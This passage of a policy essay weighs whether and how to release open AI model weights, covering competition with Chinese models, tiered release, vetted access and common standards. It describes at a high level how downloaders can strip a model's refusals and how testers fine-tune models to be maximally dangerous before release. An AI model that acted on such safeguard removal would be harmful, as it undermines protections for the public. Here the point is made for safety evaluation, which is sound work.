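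Restricting only American developers could be worse still. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over a year. Universities and startups that can't afford closed models would turn to Chinese open models, so dangerous abilities would spread anyway and fewer people would build on American models. This is a strong objection to a purely American ban on open weights, but a weaker one to a test that only the few most capable models would have to pass.

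Some people oppose open weights for economic reasons. AI policy writer Dean Ball called them "inherently decelerationist", because a company has less reason to pay for frontier research if others can give away something similar. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that this misunderstands how markets create value, and argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely.

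### Releasing weights in tiers

Developers could decide model by model whether to publish weights, a middle course between publishing everything and banning publication. Özcan and colleagues propose that a developer publish a model's weights when it has credible evidence that it can keep the risks low, and otherwise restrict access or withhold the model. They note that some of the ten most downloaded open models in 2025 were about 400 times larger than others, so one rule for all of them would make little sense.

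A safety test for a model with published weights has to account for what people can do with the weights after release. A hosted model may pass because it refuses dangerous requests, but someone who downloads it can remove the refusals. Testers therefore need to remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do without them. OpenAI did something similar before it published its GPT-OSS models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold.

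If a model fails, its developer can still offer it as a hosted service with filters, or publish a smaller version. The developer could also wait to publish the weights until other models have the same abilities and defenders have had time to prepare. Amodei mentions AE Studio and Anthropic's research on modular training as a promising way to make open models safer, and this might eventually let developers publish more.

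Giving the weights only to vetted researchers is risky because it relies on every recipient to keep them secret. Meta released its first LLaMA model this way in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. If a model is dangerous, its developer would do better to keep the weights on its own servers and let researchers work with the model there.

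Tiers also need a common standard. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The European Union's voluntary code of practice calls for developers of both open and closed general-purpose models to take safety measures before release, and Mistral reportedly committed to it in 2025. Even if Mistral and Meta observed a threshold, Moonshot and Z.ai could still publish a model above it.
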